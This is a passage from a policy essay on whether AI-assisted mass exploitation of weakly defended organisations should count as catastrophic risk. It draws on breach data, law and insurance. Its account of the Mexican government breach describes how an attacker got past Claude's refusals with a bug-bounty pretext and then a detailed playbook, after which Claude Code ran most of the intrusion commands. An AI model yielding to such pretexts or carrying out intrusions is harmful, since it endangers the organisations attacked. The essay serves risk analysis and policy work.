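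IAPS cites a different series, from the Zero Day Clock website, in which the average delay between disclosure and confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The 2018 figures in the two series differ by more than a factor of ten, so the series must measure different things. The latest Zero Day Clock figure may also overstate the fall. If the site groups vulnerabilities by disclosure date, the 2026 average can include only those that attackers exploited quickly, because any slower exploitation has not happened yet.

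Still, other data show the same trend. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time before CISA added a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. AI is unlikely to explain most of the change up to 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures.

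The best data on patching come from the security company Qualys, which analysed more than a billion records of flaws in CISA's catalogue. Qualys counts instances, so one flaw on a thousand machines counts a thousand times. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of instances in 2025 were still unpatched 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. Owners had fixed about 12% before the listing, so an attacker who started that day would have found about 88% unpatched, two and a half times as many as four weeks later.

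Those two points fit the formula with h at about 21 days, but the formula fails for older flaws. It predicts that fewer than 2% of instances would still be open four months after the listing, but Qualys found that about 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of being closed soon. A patient attacker can keep using these.

The number of flaws has grown faster than owners' capacity to fix them. Qualys counted 527 million instances of them in 2025, 7.7 times as many as at the start of its four-year series. Organisations fixed more than ever before, but the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. The true growth in exposure is probably smaller, because CISA's catalogue grew over those years and Qualys' customer base perhaps did too. Many of these machines also can't be reached from the internet. Even so, the sixfold rise in the backlog is larger than any gain an attacker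 could get from speed alone. A model that can use a wide range of old exploits may therefore be more useful for mass exploitation than a model that can use new exploits very quickly.

Organisations take longer to finish patching than these percentages might suggest, because one forgotten machine leaves the job incomplete. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026), which covers the annual breach report by the telecoms company Verizon, says the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The 13,000 organisations studied had fully patched only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%. According to CISO Platform, even strong patching programmes leave 60% to 70% of instances unpatched after a week.

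Owners of industrial equipment patch even more slowly. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that IAPS cites, only 15% patched such equipment at least once a month. Most of the figures from Qualys and Verizon probably overstate how well the typical soft target patches, since an organisation that scans for vulnerabilities and records them already does better than many.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier by CyberScoop's comparison. The data end in October 2025, before the release of any of the models that did best in the tests with known vulnerabilities.

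### The FortiGate and Mexican campaigns

In the FortiGate campaign of January and February 2026, an attacker with modest skills used AI-assisted tools to choose targets inside the networks they broke into. The attacker entered firewalls with common passwords and copied their configuration files, which contained recoverable passwords for remote access and a map of the network behind each firewall. Scripts written with AI decrypted and sorted these files. The attacker then used the stolen passwords to enter the internal networks, where another AI-assisted program listed the machines, identified the servers that control user accounts and ranked the targets. AWS judged that this much custom software would normally indicate a well-resourced development team.

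AI reduced the one-off work of preparing the campaign and the work per victim, but did much less to raise the chance of success against a difficult target. The attacker could run standard tools but could not compile custom exploits or repair ones that failed. In one case, the attacker gave a commercial AI model the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach systems that the existing tools could not reach. AWS described the intrusions as shallow overall.

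More than 600 devices is a large number for one person or a small group, but AWS doesn't say how many firewalls the attacker tried or whether any victim paid, so nobody can calculate what an attempt was worth. Some clusters of devices seem to belong to managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for others. The attacker chose victims by password alone and apparently reached these few shared suppliers by chance, as Cl0p did with MOVEit.

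The attack on the Mexican government between December 2025 and February 2026 reached fewer organisations but compromised them much more extensively. According to IAPS, the attacker compromised hundreds of internal servers at nine government organisations. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the number of records is not a count of individuals. The Israeli startup Gambit Security found the campaign through records that included the attacker's conversations with Claude.

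The attacker first told Claude the work was for a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report flaws. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that honest testers don't need to hide what they do. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, which got past the safeguards, although Claude still refused some later requests. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran about 75% of the remote commands on government computers. When Claude got stuck, the attacker consulted OpenAI's models, for example about how to move between systems. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused requests that broke its rules.

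Some victims seem to have been opportunistic choices. The attacker wanted as many government identities as possible and asked Claude where else to find them. A script could not easily have done this, because each organisation had different systems and flaws. Carlini and colleagues had predicted something close to this adaptation eight months earlier.

The scale of the Mexican breach is still uncertain. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to attract attention. Gambit describes one operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) refers to a small group. As of February 2026, researchers did not know what, if anything, the attacker had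 done with the data.

The FortiGate attacker reached devices at hundreds of organisations but got little further in most of them, while the Mexican attacker got deep into nine organisations in one country. In a third, more selective campaign in 2025, suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. IAPS reports that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. All three campaigns used models much weaker than the best ones of December 2026, so they are poor evidence of what a similar attacker could do now.

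### What limits attackers after they get in

A criminal who has broken into a system has not yet made any money. If n is the cost of turning access into money, including the work of negotiating with the victim, the attempt pays only if

p × (g − n) > c

Suppose n is $1,000 and one attempt in ten succeeds. The smallest gain worth pursuing is then $6,000 if each attempt costs $500, and $1,050 if each costs $5. Making attempts a hundred times cheaper reduces that minimum less than sixfold, and even free attempts would not bring it below $1,000. AI that only helps with breaking in therefore leaves the smallest victims unprofitable to attack.

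Herley considers this stage much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves who steal bank passwords need money mules, people who receive a transfer and pass it on in a form the bank cannot reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank starts cancelling payments, so the supply of mules limits how much thieves can steal, however many passwords they have. Access to ordinary home computers sold for only $100 to $180 per thousand machines in richer countries, or less than 20 cents each.

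Herley's examples are old and mostly concern consumers. Ransomware has since made access to organisations worth far more, and victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse. According to CyberScoop, 69% of ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay, and the median payment was almost $140,000. If 31% of victims pay that sum, an attacker can expect about $43,000 from each successful attack. (This is rough, because a median is not an average and very small firms pay much less.)

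At that price, attacks were already profitable for criminals without AI. With a one-in-ten chance of success and a cost of $500, an attempt earns about $3,800 on average after costs. Cutting the cost to $5 raises this by only 13%. If attackers still leave many such organisations alone, it is probably because they lack capable people, so automation would mainly help by letting each capable person handle more victims.

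Criminals already divide the work. Kutscher reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Ransomware operations started from an earlier compromise 30% of the time, up from 15% in 2024. Someone who can use AI to get into thousands of networks can therefore sell the access to people who know how to extort money.

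But those buyers can handle only so many victims. A group that can manage 50 extortions a month has no use for 5,000 networks, and the price of access will fall if sellers keep offering more. Herley, quoted by Roitzsch, makes the same point about stolen bank details, which lose value as the supply grows if money mules are scarce. AI could help buyers handle more victims, since a model can search stolen files for valuable material and probably write most of the messages to the victim. Laundering looks harder to automate. It depends on people and exchanges willing to handle the money, and large sums are easier for investigators to trace.

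Attackers who work at scale are also easier to notice. Herley points out that an attack on millions of people alerts defenders and attracts imitators. It also produces more victims and more evidence for police, though they may pay little attention to any one small theft. If an attacker relies on a commercial model, its developer may be watching too and can ban the account, which isn't possible with an open-weight model. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the accounts behind the Mexican attack, but only after the damage. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), sophisticated attackers continuously test the company's safeguards.

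Competition might limit profits more than any of this. If one person can use a cheap model to find and exploit an unpatched server, so can everyone else with the same model. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the easiest victims are the worst for an attacker, because every rival gets in too. They cite a study in which 72% of the machines infected with one malicious program had at least one other infection.

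When automation lowers the cost of an attempt, competition may leave each attacker with almost no profit while victims face far more attempts than before. Suppose a small firm is worth $5,000 in total to whoever breaks in. Attackers as a group can make at most ten attempts at $500 each before they spend more than there is to gain, but they can make a thousand at $5 each.

Most of these limits apply only to people who want money. A vandal, or a state that wants to do damage, can succeed without negotiating, laundering money or finding a buyer. For someone who intends to wipe a server, n is close to zero, and it hardly matters whether a rival has already broken in.

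## When many separate losses count as one catastrophe

A campaign of break-ins that costs 20,000 small firms $60,000 each causes $1.2 billion in losses. California and New York use $1 billion as the financial threshold in their legal definitions of catastrophic risk from AI, but this campaign would probably not qualify. Both states require the damage to come from a single incident and, for cyberattacks, require the AI model to have acted without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has neither condition but starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

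### Independent, correlated and cascading losses

Losses are independent if a break-in at one firm does not make a break-in at another more likely. Losses caused over a year by different attackers using different weaknesses are roughly independent. Losses are correlated if they share a cause, such as a flaw in software that all the firms run. In a cascade, a breached system brings down others that the attacker never entered, as happened to some English hospital trusts during WannaCry.

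Suppose that each of a million firms has a 2% chance of losing $60,000 to a break-in this year. On average, 20,000 firms lose $1.2 billion between them, however the losses are related. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the number of victims is

√(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140

Suppose a million firms each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing $60,000 to a cyberattack. Their total losses stay within about 2% of $1.2 billion in almost every year. If there is instead a 2% chance each year that one flaw lets an attacker into all million firms at once, the average loss is still $1.2 billion a year, but on average 49 years out of 50 have no losses and the other has losses of $60 billion.

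Real losses fall between these extremes. If N is the number of firms and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' losses, the standard deviation grows by a factor of

√(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With a million firms and a correlation of 0.01, this factor is 100, so the standard deviation rises from 140 firms to 14,000, or from $8.4 million to $840 million. Even a weak common cause is therefore enough to make an otherwise predictable annual cost very hard to predict.

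Cascades also raise the average. If each affected firm disrupts r others on average, and r is less than 1, the number of affected firms is the number breached multiplied by 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, 20,000 breached firms lead to 40,000 affected firms, and with r = 0.9 they lead to 200,000. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats all firms alike, although most small firms disrupt nobody else when they fail and a payroll company can disrupt hundreds.

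### Why equal totals can do unequal harm

The same number of break-ins does more damage when they happen together, partly because a limited number of specialists can help. Twenty thousand victims spread over a year is about 55 a day. If a country's specialists can take on 200 new victims a day, everyone gets help immediately. If all 20,000 need help after the same weekend, the last of them wait 100 days. Firms that cannot trade while they wait will lose more than $60,000, and some will close.

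Customers also find it harder to go elsewhere when many businesses shut at once. Customers of a single closed pharmacy can use another nearby, but if a flaw in pharmacy software shuts every pharmacy in a region, patients go without medicine and the harm is no longer mainly financial.

Insurance also works much better for independent losses. An insurer that expects claims of $1.2 billion every year can collect that much in premiums. One that expects $60 billion in claims once in fifty years must hold far more capital than a year's premiums would provide, buy protection from someone else, or refuse to cover the loss.

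One advantage of concentrated losses is that people notice them. Log4j got an urgent response, but a steady 55 break-ins a day might never provoke one, even though they would cost $12 billion over ten years. Independent losses can therefore do more damage in the long run, even if they are easier to absorb in any one year.

### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage of any kind and does not require it to come from one incident, attacker or flaw. The 20,000-firm campaign falls short of the threshold only because it is too small. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the campaign causes 0.6% of the required damage, and NotPetya caused about 5%. At $60,000 per firm, a campaign would have to hit about 3.3 million firms to reach $200 billion, roughly half of the firms in the United States that have employees.

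OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. It uses five criteria to decide which kinds of risk to track, and two of them concern how losses add up.

One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools available in about 2021. OpenAI adds that an outcome can be new because of its scale, its cost or who can cause it. Old exploits used against millions of firms could therefore meet this criterion.

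The other criterion is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". A worm that wiped the computers of three million firms in a day would clearly meet it. Five years of thefts with the same total cost would fit poorly, because defenders would have time to respond. OpenAI uses these criteria to choose which categories of risk to track, and it already tracks cybersecurity, so they do not determine whether a particular model is dangerous. But they suggest that the company was thinking more of sudden or irreversible disasters than of losses that build up slowly.

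### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term affects which thresholds the law requires. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

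- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

For weapons, the definition requires only that the model help a person, but for cyberattacks the model has to act alone. A criminal who chooses the victims, directs the model and steps in when it gets stuck is providing human intervention, so the campaign appears to fall outside the definition however much damage it does. This requirement would have excluded both the FortiGate and Mexican campaigns, even with a hundred times as many victims.

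The law is less clear about a case where someone tells a model to extort as many firms as it can and then leaves it alone for a month. The law does not specify whether setting the goal counts as meaningful oversight. If setting the goal does not count, the cyber part of the definition covers fully automated mass exploitation but excludes a campaign in which a model does 90% of the work.

The law also does not define "single incident". A worm released once is fairly clearly one incident, even if it reaches 150 countries. A six-week campaign of breaking into firms one after another could count as one incident or thousands.

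The history of the bill favours the narrower reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses a July 2025 draft that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and required only that the model "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". One criminal's AI-assisted campaign against 20,000 firms would easily have qualified. Both phrases were gone from a later version that the committee also analysed. Courts often take such a deletion as a sign that legislators did not want to cover what the deleted words described.

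Even a fully automated campaign that counted as one incident might not reach $1 billion, because the law counts only damage to or loss of property. The total passes the threshold only if more than $50,000 of each firm's $60,000 loss qualifies. AGORA's text includes intangible property but excludes falls in share value, and it does not mention lost sales or staff time. If $15,000 of each firm's loss came from lost sales and a court did not accept this as a loss of property, the total would be $900 million.

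Deaths and injuries could matter more than money if the victims included hospitals. An attack that locked 200 small hospitals out of their records would qualify if it met the other conditions and led to one death or serious injury at just over a quarter of the hospitals.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act narrowed in a similar way. An earlier text of the bill from the State Senate covered at least $1 billion in damage that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled", and did not require the damage to come from a single incident. The model had to act with limited human intervention, but aiding someone else's crime was enough. The governor signed a version in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises it as covering 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage.

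An amendment replaced that definition before it took effect. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's numbers, single-incident requirement and wording on human oversight. According to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

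In its policy proposals, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends that US federal law define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. It also recommends that developers test their models for "offensive cyber operations", with no condition about human oversight. If Congress adopted both proposals, developers might have to test whether their models can help with mass exploitation, even though most such help would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

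Neither state law prevents a developer from going further and setting a threshold for human-directed mass exploitation. In California, a large developer that set one would have to follow it, because breaking its own framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

### SB 1047 and the European code

California had considered a broader definition a year earlier in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill as introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "via a single incident or multiple related incidents". The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". It applied if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions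 for them, so it could cover attacks directed by a person.

This wording dealt with both problems in SB 53 but required the victims to be critical infrastructure. The California Legislature defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. At $60,000 each, more than 8,300 of the 20,000 firms would have had to qualify as critical infrastructure, and few small firms would.

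A separate part of the bill covered $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The damage did not have to involve critical infrastructure or come from a single incident, so an automated campaign against ordinary firms would have qualified at less than half the size of the example.

The European Union, by contrast, sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the Act. The code lists cyber offence as a systemic risk, which it describes as enabling "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, for example by lowering barriers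 for attackers or helping them scale up. Under the code, developers should also consider how quickly a harm spreads, whether it cascades and whether it is reversible.

The code could therefore cover the 20,000-firm campaign whether or not a person directed it. The main obstacle is the word "sophisticated", since the campaign might use only old exploits. The code also leaves developers to decide how many victims make an attack large-scale.

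OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework combines the European and Californian approaches. The framework's description of cyber offence closely follows the code and includes "attack scaling". Its general definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, but does not require the model to act without human oversight. A human-run campaign could therefore count under the framework if it was a single incident, but it would not count under the Californian law that the framework is partly meant to satisfy.

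### How insurers define one event

Insurers have argued for decades about whether many losses count as one event, because who pays depends on it. A typical cyber policy treats related incidents at the same firm as one, so the firm pays one deductible and the insurer pays up to one limit. Whether losses at different firms count as one event matters mostly in reinsurance, which insurers buy to protect themselves. Reinsurers often pay only when the losses from one event exceed a certain amount.

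Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 of the 20,000 firms and pays each of them $60,000, or $120 million in total. Its reinsurance covers losses above $50 million from any one event. If the campaign counts as one event, the insurer gets $70 million back. If it counts as 2,000 events, the insurer gets nothing back, because each loss is only $60,000.

Whether separate losses count as one depends heavily on the contract's wording. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords distinguished between contracts that add up losses from one "event" and those that add up losses from one "originating cause". An event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way. A cause can be a continuing state of affairs, so it can connect many more losses. An unpatched flaw in popular software looks more like a cause than an event.

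English courts also consider how closely losses are linked in time, place, cause and human intention. Place means little when one person runs a campaign against firms in 55 countries, but that person's intention would often link the losses strongly.

In the best-known dispute of this kind, over the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, the number of occurrences depended on the wording of each insurer's contract. Some insurers were bound by a definition of an occurrence that included losses from "one series of similar causes", so for them the two planes counted as one. For others, whose contracts had no such definition, a jury found that there had been two.

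Reinsurance for natural disasters often counts losses as one event only if they fall within a fixed period, such as 72 hours for a storm. A 72-hour limit suits malware that spreads in a weekend, as WannaCry did, but it would split the FortiGate campaign into about a dozen events. Cyber reinsurance has no standard definition of an event.

Some insurers limit their exposure to correlated losses. Since 2021, Chubb has offered cyber policies with separate terms for "widespread events", which include the exploitation of a severe known vulnerability at many unrelated organisations. Chubb also has a clause on neglected software, which gives a firm 45 days to install a patch and then reduces the insurer's share of the loss in stages. A firm that loses $60,000 through a year-old flaw might bear much of the cost itself.

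### The Cyber Monitoring Centre

Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre is a non-profit organisation that grades cyber events from one to five, much as meteorologists grade hurricanes. One of its aims is to reduce insurance disputes. The Society for Computers and Law's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, by someone who helped lead the project, argues that many small and medium-sized firms cannot survive a long wait for a disputed payment.

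The Centre considers events that affect several organisations and could cost more than £100 million, according to SC Media UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*. A technical committee chaired by Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, aims to grade each event within 30 days. It uses a grid that combines the cost to the British economy with the number of organisations affected, so two events with the same cost can get different grades.

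The UK Cyber Monitoring Centre counts an organisation as affected if it loses at least £1,000 in its British operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* lists the costs the Centre includes, such as lost business, restoring data, ransoms and effects on other organisations. The Centre leaves out fines, legal liability and harm to individuals, partly because nobody knows these costs soon after an event. This is a serious limitation for data theft. In a 2024 trial of the method, the Centre found that some of the most discussed attacks had not been the most damaging to the British economy. Computer Weekly gives MOVEit as an example.

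In June 2025, the Centre graded the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as a single category two event because the same group had claimed both, they happened close together and the methods were similar. By this reasoning, one criminal's campaign against 20,000 firms would also be a single event.

The Centre counted knock-on losses as part of a single event when it graded the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover later that year. The attackers breached one company, but the Centre estimated the cost at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers that had to stop work when the factories did. It gave the attack a grade of three, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* discusses.

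At $1.30 to the pound, each firm in the example loses about £46,000, so the campaign would qualify for a grade if about 2,200 of the victims were British. The table shows how the campaign fares under each definition if one criminal directs it with an AI model's help.

| Definition | Smallest harm that counts | Must it be one incident? | Can a person direct the attack? | Does the $1.2 billion campaign count? |
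| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Yes | No, far too small |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, as an example | Yes, in that example | Yes | If it is one incident |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses | Yes | No | No |
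| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | No, one course of conduct is enough | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1047, cyberattack provision | Mass casualties or $500 million | No | Yes, if the model gives precise instructions | Only if over 8,300 victims are critical infrastructure |
| EU code | No figure | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre | £100 million in Britain | Yes, but it can combine related attacks | Yes | If about 2,200 victims are British |

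### A hundred attackers with the same model

Now suppose a hundred criminals who have never heard of each other use the same model, and each breaks into 200 firms. The total is still $1.2 billion, but each criminal is responsible for only $12 million.

Under SB 53, each campaign would be about an eightieth of the necessary size, even if the model had acted alone. The campaigns could not be combined under the July draft either, because a hundred unconnected criminals are not engaged in one course of conduct. They might have been combined under SB 1047, which did not require a "series of cyberattacks" to have one attacker. The earlier New York text fits this case better because its test was how much harm a developer's model had enabled, which is most naturally measured by adding up the harm from all the model's users.

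OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no condition about incidents, so the number of attackers makes no difference. The EU code covers the situation fairly directly by referring to lower barriers for attackers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre would have less reason to count the attacks as one event than it had with the two retailers, because no single group carried out the attacks. An insurer with an "originating cause" contract could argue that the model was the common cause, but a reinsurer would presumably reply that the cause was a hundred separate decisions to commit a crime.

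Losses can be correlated even when the attackers are unconnected. If a hundred of them use the model to exploit the same flaw in the week after its patch is released, the victims need help at the same time, just as if one attacker had hit them all. Even if the attackers use different flaws, the release of a more capable model could give all of them the same new ability on the same day.

When a developer sets a threshold, the relevant harm is the total across all hundred campaigns, because its one decision about whether to release the model, and with what safeguards, affects all hundred attackers. Someone investigating a crime, by contrast, has good reason to treat the campaigns separately. A single-incident requirement makes more sense for deciding when a company must report a past incident than for deciding how dangerous a model is.

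However, the developer should count only the uplift from its model. If the criminals would have broken into 14,000 of the 20,000 firms with other tools, the uplift is the remaining 6,000 break-ins and the $360 million in losses they caused. Uplift is much harder to estimate for a hundred attackers than for one, because investigators might never discover that a hundred unrelated criminals had used the same model.

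## The arguments for and against a mass-exploitation threshold

Suppose one AI model can break into a well-defended bank, but needs $500,000 of computing to do it. Another can break into 50,000 small firms with unpatched systems for a few dollars each, but fails against any organisation with competent security staff. Attacking all the small firms with the first model would cost $25 billion, so neither model can replace the other. Which one needs the stronger safeguards?

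Most existing thresholds would rank a model that can breach a bank as more dangerous than one that can breach 50,000 small firms. But if each firm lost $60,000, the second model could do $3 billion of damage, which only an exceptionally bad bank breach would match. The comparison also depends on what attackers could do without either model. If free tools already let them into 48,000 of the firms, the second model would add only $120 million of damage.

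Nobody appears to have published a complete case for a mass-exploitation threshold, although parts of one are scattered across developers' frameworks and research on the economics of attacks. As a reconstruction, the argument has four premises:

1. A threshold should reflect how much harm a model could do, however easy the attack is.
2. Break-ins at many weakly defended organisations can add up to severe harm.
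3. AI removes the shortage of skilled labour that has limited such attacks.
4. A threshold that requires hardened targets would come too late, because models learn to attack soft targets first.

The strongest objections to the threshold are that nobody has measured how much AI adds to mass exploitation, and that anyone can download models that are only months behind the best ones.

### Harm or uplift

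An old exploit can harm its victim as much as a new one. OpenAI already accepts this reasoning for biological and chemical threats. Its High threshold covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, while novel threats fall under its Critical threshold. A mass-exploitation threshold would similarly cover models that help people exploit known vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's biological threshold is a precedent for covering known methods, but only where the model adds a lot. Very few people can make a known biological weapon, whereas anyone can download exploits for many known vulnerabilities. The biological threshold also counts only help beyond the tools available in 2021, and novice hackers already had some quite good tools by then.

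Several developers think a threshold should depend on what AI adds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon's cyber threshold requires material uplift beyond publicly available research or tools. Anthropic applies the same principle in a draft scale for jailbreak severity. One of the scale's four measures is capability gain, meaning how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond their existing tools. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

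Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Log4j. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have provided a considerable gain. One that did so today would score zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

A rating of zero uplift seems right for a model that helps find Log4Shell, but it would be wrong for one that could break into thousands of different products containing the flaw. Attackers in 2021 had to adapt their method to each product, which a scanner does not do for them. A developer therefore has to measure uplift on the step that limits attackers, which is rarely discovery when the flaw is old and well known.

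Difficulty is still a useful sign of uplift, because a model that can do something few people can do probably adds a lot. But it fails as a sign when many people can do something once and nobody can afford to do it 50,000 times. The objection is therefore a good reason to change "harm" to "added harm" in the first premise, but not a reason to require a hardened target.

Anthropic's scale also measures breadth, because a technique that works on many targets does far more damage than one that works once. However, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if millions of systems have that vulnerability. Raters can raise the final score when they think the formula underestimates the danger. Anthropic's example is a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. An old flaw that is just as widespread could presumably justify the same adjustment, but Anthropic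 does not mention that case.

### Whether small losses can become severe

Past episodes of mass exploitation mostly count against the second premise. Even NotPetya fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the hypothetical campaign against 50,000 firms would reach only 1.5% of that level.

But no publicly known attack on a hardened target has cost hundreds of billions of dollars either. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical because of what it could do in tests, without waiting for a disaster. A footnote in OpenAI's framework accepts that new risks may require safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". It would be inconsistent for a developer to rely on forecasts for hardened targets but reject them for soft targets.

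The forecast still has to be plausible. Losses at OpenAI's level, taken as $200 billion, would require millions of small firms as victims, more than any criminal group could negotiate with. A destructive worm might reach that many. Otherwise, a large number of attackers would have to use the same model. If each attacker broke into about 333 firms, it would take 10,000 attackers to cause $200 billion in losses, but only 50 to cause $1 billion.

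The premise is therefore much easier to defend at the $1 billion level used in state laws than at OpenAI's level. The premise also depends on adding up the harm from all of a model's users. If a developer considers only what one attacker could do, a self-spreading program is almost the only way that attacks on soft targets could cause $200 billion in losses.

### What AI adds to scanners and botnets

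Irregular, whose argument about scarce attackers supports the third premise, also criticises early tests for focusing on whether a model could complete a whole intrusion alone. Those tests could miss a model that sped up the hardest steps and left a person to do the rest.

The obvious objection is that attackers automated mass exploitation long before language models. Scanners find vulnerable systems, and botnets (networks of hijacked computers that one attacker controls) can try passwords and exploits continuously. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about finding vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing and attacking systems.

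Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with existing technology or with a more restricted release. They divide the assessment into six steps: identifying the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that the model adds risk, the ease of defending against that risk, and the remaining uncertainty. They wrote the framework for open models, but it works for mass exploitation too.

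The threat is a person of modest skill who uses known flaws and weak passwords against thousands of organisations. Scanners and public exploits already make this possible to some extent. Patches and two-factor authentication stop much of it where organisations use them.

Evidence of added risk is harder to find. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Since then, attackers have used AI in real intrusions, including the FortiGate and Mexican campaigns, though they used commercial services. Neither campaign shows what the same attacker would have achieved without AI. A controlled trial, in which some volunteers use a model and others use only ordinary tools, could measure the difference. Nobody seems to have published one for attacks on large numbers of varied systems.

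The PHP2Shell firewall campaign suggests where a model could help attackers. The attacker knew the software versions of about 5,000 firewalls but tried only 240, which ran suitable versions and were in four countries, and got into 24. If a model had adapted the exploit to every version and the attacker had ignored location, the attacker would have compromised about 500 at the same success rate of one in ten. The scanner had already found all of these targets, so the whole increase would have come from adapting the exploit and attacking more widely. The true success rate would probably be lower, because an attacker would start with the versions that are easiest to exploit.

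In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) define marginal risk to include threats that AI amplifies as well as those it introduces, so a much larger version of an old attack can qualify. They expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, although they found that most AI-driven attacks on software were still research demonstrations. That finding soon became outdated, given the campaigns of the following winter.

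Kapoor and colleagues were more optimistic about ease of defence. Defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so automated analysis should favour them. But this argument depends on defenders continuing to invest in the necessary tools. A bank probably will, but a dental practice with an old server and nobody responsible for it probably won't, so the same model can add more risk for soft targets than for hardened ones.

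The third premise is therefore plausible but poorly measured. Scanners and botnets are consistent with it, since they work best when targets are nearly identical. The premise is more convincing for attackers who want to destroy things than for those who want money, because the second group still has to negotiate with victims and launder the proceeds.

### Early warning and open-weight models

About five months before OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks. The models come from different companies, so the interval only roughly indicates how long a model might threaten weakly defended targets before anyone can show that it threatens hardened ones.

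In practice, neither company left its strongest models unprotected during those months. The fourth premise matters more for a developer that would add safeguards only after a model had breached a hardened target.

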